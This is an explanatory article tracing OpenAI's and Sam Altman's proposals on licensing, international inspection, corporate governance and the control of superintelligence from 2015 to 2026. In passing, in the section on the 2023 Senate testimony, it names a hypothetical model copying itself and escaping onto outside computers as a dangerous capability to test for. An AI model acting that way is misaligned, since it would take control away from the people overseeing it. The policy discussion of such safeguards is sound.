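# OpenAI and Sam Altman on Government and Company Control of Superintelligence

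## What did OpenAI first promise about who would hold AGI?

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Altman is now its chief executive. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a May 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. OpenAI gave no test for whether a system meets either definition, although one of its main promises depends on somebody recognising when a project is close to AGI.

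"Control" of such systems can mean at least three things:

- setting the rules, as a legislature or regulator does when it decides what a developer may build or release;
- owning or running the project, as companies do now and as a government would after nationalisation, the state takeover of a private firm;
- deciding how a finished system is used, by whom and for what.

In 2015 Altman wanted governments to write the rules for the technology and a nonprofit to own it. A government can regulate an industry without owning any of it, as the United States does with its airlines, so readers can infer little about his views on ownership from what he said about regulation.

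### Altman's posts and emails of 2015

Before OpenAI existed, Altman argued for regulation on his personal blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he proposed that the US government and all other governments regulate its development. He wanted a new agency to do this because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust.

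Under the proposal, regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training such a system. Companies would periodically show officials what their systems could do, but could keep their methods secret. Past a certain checkpoint, the rules might require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent more than accidents. He expected most companies to comply because their investors would not want to break major laws, and he did not believe that "a little bit of regulation" would cost the United States its lead.

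He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman system should detect others under development and otherwise have no effect on the world. He did not ask in the post for a government to build or own the system, though he expected governments to commit more resources than any private company once they took the matter seriously.

Ownership came up a few months later, in an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which the US government ran, Altman's would have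 a private sponsor, startup-like pay for the staff, and technology that "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, quotes the rest of the email from the court exhibit, including Altman's assurance that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

In an email to Musk that November, which OpenAI later published, he also proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The board would consist of Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect.

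### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI turned these intentions into public commitments in its Charter. It promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, the obligation to put another party's interests first, was to humanity, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It committed to safety research, and argued that it also had to stay at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would give it too little influence. It promised to work with other research and policy institutions, but warned that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

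OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled even if it did not build AGI itself, as long as its work helped others to do so.

The Charter does not contain the word "government" or mention a regulator, an inspection or a law, although Altman had put state regulation at the centre of his plan three years earlier. The two are compatible, since a company normally uses its charter to make promises about its own conduct rather than to propose legislation. But the Charter left OpenAI to decide what "unduly" meant and whether it was keeping its other promises.

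### The stop-and-assist clause

In its most unusual promise, under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

OpenAI neither defined "value-aligned" nor appointed anyone to judge whether a rival qualifies. That leaves the decision with its own leadership, who have the most to lose by saying yes. If they never recognised a qualifying rival, OpenAI could leave the promise in place indefinitely without acting on it. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI's position was that the other frontier AI companies were not aligned with the mission. It also noted that OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and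 intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. The promise's wording allows for either, since a "project" need not be a company.

OpenAI gave only an example of what would trigger the clause, a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Applying that test requires a shared view of what counts as AGI and an estimate that a competitor's odds are above 50%, even though the competitor's best models may be secret. The clause also requires the rival to be ahead, which makes it easiest to avoid in a close race, when it is most needed. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance within two years and itself 65%, the rival would pass the numerical test, but OpenAI could argue that nobody was about to build AGI "before we do" and keep competing.

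In a January 2025 interview quoted in the open letter, Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, so if his forecast is right, some project will be within two years of success by January 2027 at the latest.

Enforcement is weaker still. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it said that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial stake. Those agreements would protect OpenAI if it chose to stop, but they did not let a rival force it to stop. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit as a charity, have a stronger claim to enforce the Charter. To get a corporate restructuring through their review, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which says the company "will publish" the Charter and describes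 it as the principles OpenAI will use to carry out its mission. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and the only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain (2026) interprets this as a duty to adopt the Charter. The verb in the agreement is narrower, so a judge might find that OpenAI had complied by leaving the Charter page online. In the same September 2026 update, the campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

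### What changed in "Our principles"

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles to guide OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It restates the mission, but its contents differ a good deal from the Charter's.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist it by giving everyone access and by deciding key AI questions democratically |
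| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing, start assisting | No such promise |
| Governments | Not mentioned | Partners in solving serious safety problems; may need new economic models |
| Fiduciary duty to humanity, conflicts of interest | Both included | Neither included |
| Computing infrastructure | A need for "substantial resources" | Huge amounts, to make AI cheap and widely available |

"AGI" appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in the new text. The new text's nearest equivalent to the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment is in its discussion of resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI must collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause and, unlike the Charter, involves governments in it. However, Altman doesn't specify what would trigger a pause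 or promise that OpenAI would give up its lead to anyone.

Altman says OpenAI is revising its principles because the future is unpredictable and the company must update its positions as it learns. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. He also acknowledges that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world, and promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change. He does not mention the Charter in the post, so he does not explain why the clause is missing.

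Altman did not withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI's site still carried it in August 2026, as the California agreement requires. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. Neither text specifies whether the Charter or the principles take precedence if they conflict.

The German technology outlet heise suggested in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) that OpenAI's stand against concentrated power could be a reaction to political pressure and looming regulation. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objected that Altman's alternative to concentration was public access to powerful AI, not competition among providers. Wide access lets more people use a system but doesn't change who owns it. Altman and Brockman later gave competition more weight in a November 2026 OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that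 it helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's leadership

If OpenAI largely judges its own promises, it matters who can overrule the people running it. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he said that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business, that binding commitments capped what investors could earn, and that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

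Six months later, on 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether a board would halt a dangerous project, but it does show that people with no vote on the board could reverse such a serious decision within a week.

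OpenAI then tried to change the structure. Its December 2024 plan, as Not For Private Gain described it, would have created a separate nonprofit for philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. After nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general, the company settled in October 2025 on an arrangement that kept the nonprofit in charge but removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owns 26% of the business, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors own the remaining 47%.

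The foundation's 26% stake matters less for control than it appears to, because the foundation appoints and removes the company's directors through a special share, Class N. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that it could sell all its equity and still choose the board. Under the California agreement, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay. Inside the company, an advisory group assesses each model's risks, but Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or a designated stand-in decides whether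 a model is safe to release, unless the committee steps in.

The weak point is that the two boards overlap. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics of the restructuring, counts nine of the foundation's eleven directors who also serve on the board of the company they are meant to oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Altman sits on both boards. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, by journalists at Transformer, described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

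Altman had described to the Senate an arrangement that reserved AGI for the nonprofit, but the California agreement contains no such clause. The foundation now controls AGI by choosing directors and through its safety committee, which can stop a release. California's attorney general receives notice of major changes and can go to court over the agreement, but has no vote on what OpenAI builds.

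## What role did OpenAI and Altman ask governments to play in 2023?

In February 2023 OpenAI asked governments to monitor the largest AI projects. By the end of May it wanted governments to license those projects and eventually put them under an international inspectorate. Almost all of these requests were about who sets the rules, but in one sentence OpenAI also suggested that governments could set up such a project themselves.

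### February: insight into large training runs

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, posted on 24 February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it wanted the benefits, access and governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared", but it did not name an institution that would do the sharing. Its more specific suggestions were mostly for developers. It proposed that they submit to independent audits before releasing new systems and perhaps, later, to independent review before training them. It suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power, or compute, used to create new models. It also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run (the process that produces a model), release a model or withdraw one.

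Only one of these suggestions involved governments. It was that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", which would give officials information about the runs but no power to block them. OpenAI pointed mainly to its own arrangements for restraint, including its cap on profits, the nonprofit's control and the Charter's stop-and-assist clause.

OpenAI expected that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. It said that an AGI that sped up its own development could change the world very quickly, and that society might need time to adapt even if the technical safety problems were solved. It also warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm.

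### 16 May: a licence that an agency can take away

Altman went further when he testified to a Senate subcommittee three months later. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records Senator John Kennedy asking each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge for a day. Altman gave three:

- a new agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence;
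- safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, which a model would have to pass before deployment;
- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business this way, and Altman said it clearly should.

Altman did not want licences for the models that existed then. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for when AI approached AGI, which he said might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold, Altman said one based on compute would be easiest, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel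 biological agents. A regulator can check planned compute before training starts, but a licence to begin training based on capabilities would have to rely on a forecast, because the regulator can't test them until the model exists.

Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives for companies to comply. The difference matters because licensing would let the government block a project, while registration would only inform it that the project exists. In June, OpenAI backed both for future generations of the most capable models. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to a US Commerce Department agency, suggested that developers could need a licence before creating a model likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to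 be safe", and that the firms supplying the computing power could need licences too.

Senator Dick Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with systems built abroad. Altman replied that the United States should act first but that only something global would be effective, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because it had power over the companies involved and advanced chips were in limited supply. He also told Graham that a world organisation was not necessary if the controls had global effect. American standards could work without a treaty, although other governments would have less say in them.

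The other witnesses at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, supported the idea and wanted a safety review before any system reached 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed it and preferred to have existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI. Altman rejected the six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter. He argued that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, but he expected that developers would one day find something they did not understand and have to stop.

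### 22 May: "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman and colleagues published their proposal for superintelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They had three ideas for managing this. One was technical research on making a superintelligence safe, which they called an open problem, and the other two involved governments.

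OpenAI and Altman wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and gave two examples of how. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree" to limit how fast frontier AI capability grew each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

In a joint project, governments would be founders and perhaps operators, which is the closest OpenAI came in 2023 to proposing public control of AI development itself. Under a yearly limit on capability growth, the companies would continue separately at a slower pace. OpenAI did not choose between the two, or say who would own the joint project or how anyone would measure a year's growth in capability. In February it had suggested limiting the growth of compute, which is much easier to measure.

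Altman and his colleagues also proposed an international body, "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a system was deployed and how it was secured. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, then individual countries would put it into law, and the international body would come later. The body would deal with existential risk, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

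Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI put the systems of 2023, including everything it was then selling, in this category because it judged their risks to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

"Governance of superintelligence" called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and said that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults". OpenAI said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this but planned to experiment. Individual users would control how their AI behaved within those bounds.

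OpenAI and Altman gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping it would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it was falling every year, the number of developers was rising, and a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

That argument also counts against their own proposal, because an inspectorate has to find secret projects too, and falling costs make them harder to find. Unlike a ban, licensing gives developers who can get a licence a reason to come forward. But either system would have to catch a government that thinks it can win by cheating.

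### How the scheme would treat one project

OpenAI never set out a single procedure, but one can be pieced together from the testimony, the May post and the June comment. Suppose a company has trained a model just below the threshold and now plans a run with ten times as much compute.

The company needed no permission for the earlier model, but for the new one it registers the training run and applies for a licence. Its data centre may need a licence as well. Inspectors check whether the company could keep thieves from copying the finished model. After training, the company and outside experts test whether the model can escape its computers or help someone design a pathogen. If the model fails, the company can't release it. If it passes, the authority can still restrict the release, for example to a few hundred vetted customers, and can withdraw the licence if the company breaks the conditions.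 If there is also a yearly limit on capability growth and the model would exceed it, the company has to wait.

The company would still decide whether to attempt the project, how to design the model, whom to hire and what to charge, and its owners would keep the profits. The company would lose the final say over whether to start the training run, how much security was enough, and when and how widely to release the model. The public would somehow set the outer limits on the system's behaviour. If governments chose the joint project instead, many of the company's remaining decisions could pass to whoever ran that project.

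### How far the IAEA comparison holds

The IAEA has less power than the body OpenAI described. It inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to military programmes, as Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that it cannot punish a country that breaks the rules. It can report the country to its members and to the UN Security Council, which then decide how to respond.

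Iran shows both the value and the limits of this. Whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors found Iran in violation of its treaty obligations. After sanctions and negotiations, Iran accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018, which badly weakened it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Wasil found that the agency that polices chemical weapons depends on great powers in the same way. After it found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria and held a veto.

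An AI agency with only these powers could announce that a lab had broken the rules, but could not close the lab. The United States and China could each veto Security Council action against their own labs. OpenAI also wanted the agency to cover "any effort" above the threshold, presumably including a superpower's military project, but the IAEA's inspections were not designed to restrain countries that already had nuclear weapons.

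A second difficulty is that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. Afina and Lewis argued that AI, as general-purpose software, would be difficult or impossible to contain in this way. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for products, and an international body modelled on the UN's climate science panel. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also doubted the model's fit, but granted that IAEA safeguards give confidence that countries are not diverting nuclear material.

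Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Defenders of the comparison think this concentration is enough to make oversight feasible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) proposed that the US government track the data centres capable of producing frontier models and require checks on customers who buy large amounts of compute, which would give inspectors a list of sites to examine.

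AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argued against governing AI on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. Smugglers had already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms might eventually match foreign suppliers, and better algorithms could reduce the need for top-end chips. If developers needed half as much compute each year for a given capability, a model that took 1,000 units today would take 125 in three years. A fixed compute threshold would soon miss dangerous projects, while lowering it would cover more and more developers. Electricity use is an even weaker signal, because it shows that a data centre is busy but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

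OpenAI's proposal left ordinary models alone, so some of the criticism does not apply to it. A very large training run still needs many chips in a few places, and those chips are easier to find than software. But once the run is over, the model is a file that someone can copy, so inspectors would have to act before the run ends.

Defenders also say that the IAEA is useful despite its failures. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* called such organisations "an imperfect but instructive model". The IAEA dates from 1957, a tense phase of the Cold War, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, so rivalry between great powers does not rule out an agency. Wasil argued that trusted inspections have value even where enforcement is weak, and that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learned how to build the systems safely. This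 goal is more modest than permanent non-proliferation and better suited to the chip supply chain.

### Would the leading companies capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to police. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Marcus warned of rules that looked like action but mainly kept out small competitors who could not afford to comply. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" regulators who lack enough money and scientists.

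Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that start-ups and open-source developers should have room to work. The threshold would protect small companies, but any that tried to reach the frontier would have to cross it and would then face costs that an established lab could bear more easily. Altman also said that very few companies could afford to train frontier models, so a licence might add little to a barrier that was already high.

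The wording of the June comment makes OpenAI's position look less self-serving. If developers needed a licence only for models likely to surpass those already shown to be safe, the burden would fall on the leading developers, and a company catching up might not need one. But somebody has to decide which models count as safe, and the leading labs had most of the relevant knowledge. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. The lawsuits Hawley proposed would avoid the problem of a captured agency, though Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Courts also usually act after the damage is done, so they offer little protection against a risk to everyone's survival.

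### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

A month after the hearing, TIME reported that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act, then the most comprehensive AI law being prepared anywhere. The article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), relied on documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page paper on the draft law that September.

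OpenAI did not want the law to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as "high risk" by default. That label would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The company also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to be able to make urgent safety updates without a lengthy official assessment.

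The version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had lobbied for. It left out the disputed amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents do not show how much of the result was due to OpenAI. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the company's views, that both the draft and the technology had since changed, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

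The lobbying does not directly contradict what Altman told the Senate, because it came eight months earlier and concerned existing products, whereas he wanted licences for future systems above a threshold that GPT-3 would not have reached. But in May 2023, the same month he asked senators for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning, saying OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI was asking for strict rules on systems that nobody had built and lighter rules on the products it was already selling. That position is consistent with a sincere belief that the serious danger lay ahead, but it also suited OpenAI commercially in 2023.

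## How has OpenAI's case for government oversight changed since 2024?

In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI stopped asking for licences and instead sought voluntary cooperation with the federal government and relief from state laws. In 2026 it asked for binding rules again, but not for the agency Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023, which could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Its statements are easiest to compare by whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them, whether they would apply internationally, and which developers they would cover.

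### From licences to voluntary partnership

In a Washington Post article of 25 July 2024, Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and presented it as a contest between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He wanted the United States to invest in security, data centres and power, and to lead a coalition of like-minded countries. He did not mention licences, and he now treated the international inspectorate proposed in 2023 as only one possible model. He also suggested linking national AI safety institutes, or copying the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names.

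A month later OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors, or the state's attorney general could have sued them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were, and that Congress had not acted. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

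Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony. But SB 1047 was milder than Altman's proposal, since it would not have required developers to get permission to build or release anything.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, in which participating companies would get relief from state laws on the safety of frontier models. The main legal change would have been to remove obligations. OpenAI argued that the state laws would burden American companies but not their Chinese competitors.

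On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful AI. He favoured a single, light-touch federal framework. The licence he proposed in 2023 was meant for future systems, which by his own forecast in January 2025 were less than four years away.

In *AI progress and recommendations*, a November 2025 post, OpenAI again distinguished between present and future systems. It wanted minimal new regulation for almost all current uses of AI and no patchwork of fifty state laws. For superintelligence, it doubted that ordinary regulation would achieve much. It expected to work closely with the executive branches and related agencies of several countries, such as the AI safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Executive agencies can move faster than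 a legislature and have access to classified intelligence. But an understanding between a company and an administration doesn't have the force of a statute, and the next administration can drop it.

Altman sounded more urgent at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. He said the world urgently needed AI safeguards and might need a body like the IAEA that could respond quickly to changing circumstances.

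### Mandatory tests, but no veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI set out what it wanted from Congress in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. The blueprint gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. They would also have to hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents, protect model weights from theft and publish their safety plans.

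CAISI could recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". If it found that a new model's safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen were easy to defeat, the company would have to publish the finding and explain its response, but could still release the model. The company could also release the model if CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, a weaker requirement than passing one.

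The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision markup of the blueprint, singled out the lack of a blocking power and contrasted it with a framework under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. OpenAI had practical reasons for restraint. It wanted CAISI's duties to grow with its resources, and it did not want a single gatekeeper. A new agency with a veto and too few specialists could hold up harmless products for months. But OpenAI also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab. Under its blueprint, the government would learn a good deal about that pace but would need further legislation to change it.

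The blueprint also called for the federal law to pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation for Congress to build on. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that a separate 269-page draft federal bill had appeared at the same time, and that people were already arguing about its pre-emption clauses before he had read it.

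### An international organisation that could slow development

Six days after the blueprint, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up. They thought this necessary because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". A lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

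Altman and Pachocki presented this idea as a long-held OpenAI belief, and it does go back to 2023. But they described the organisation's powers more vaguely, writing that it "helps coordinate", whereas in 2023 Altman and his colleagues had listed inspections, audits and restrictions on deployment. They did not say who could order a slowdown, whether a country could refuse, or how much computing power or capability would bring a project under the organisation.

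In the same post they announced plans that would make such an organisation more necessary. They expected AI that does AI research to determine the speed of progress within a few years, and OpenAI believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. They justified this by arguing that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is a hard research problem on which researchers will need AI's help. That may be true, but the same systems could also make models more capable. Without an outside limit, OpenAI would decide how to divide its effort between alignment and capability.

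### September: a request for binding rules

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the company's clearest request for legislation on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development required "more than voluntary commitments". He wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, with obligations that grew with a system's capabilities. The rules would apply to the handful of well-funded labs building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He also warned against using the rules to restrict open models, most of which compete on cost and control.

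Lehane wanted governments to agree on ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently drive the development of more capable successors. He said this was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development had to slow or stop, and said a lab that could not meet them without slowing down should put safety first. He referred readers to the June blueprint for the design of the federal law, so the evaluator he had in mind still had no veto.

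He was more willing than before to let states act first. OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature:

- SB 813, to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, to set standards for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, to protect children who use companion chatbots;
- AB 1864, to make suppliers of synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards.

Newsom signed two of the four bills, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar rules that Congress later turns into national law. He acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

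Lehane also wanted frontier labs to start writing common standards immediately, with or without government support, beginning with how they monitor their own models for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a standards project the company was already backing, which aims to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries. Labs can write technical standards faster than Congress can, but a voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it, and the companies writing it have an interest in keeping it affordable. Lehane said industry standards should complement binding law, not replace it.

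Two weeks later Altman made the case to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control, and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He asked for rapid incident reporting and for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also promised that OpenAI would slow down on its own when necessary, and said it had done so before (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

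### November: limits on superintelligence relative to people

On 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went beyond standards and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In their post, they argued that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control of the future, and that this was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capabilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. First, labs should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Second, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender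 humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

The proposal resembles the yearly limit on capability growth that Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023, but it restricts how far AI may get ahead of people rather than how fast it improves. A threshold that nobody may cross without proof of safeguards would also work much like a licence, except that a licence requires someone to issue it. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

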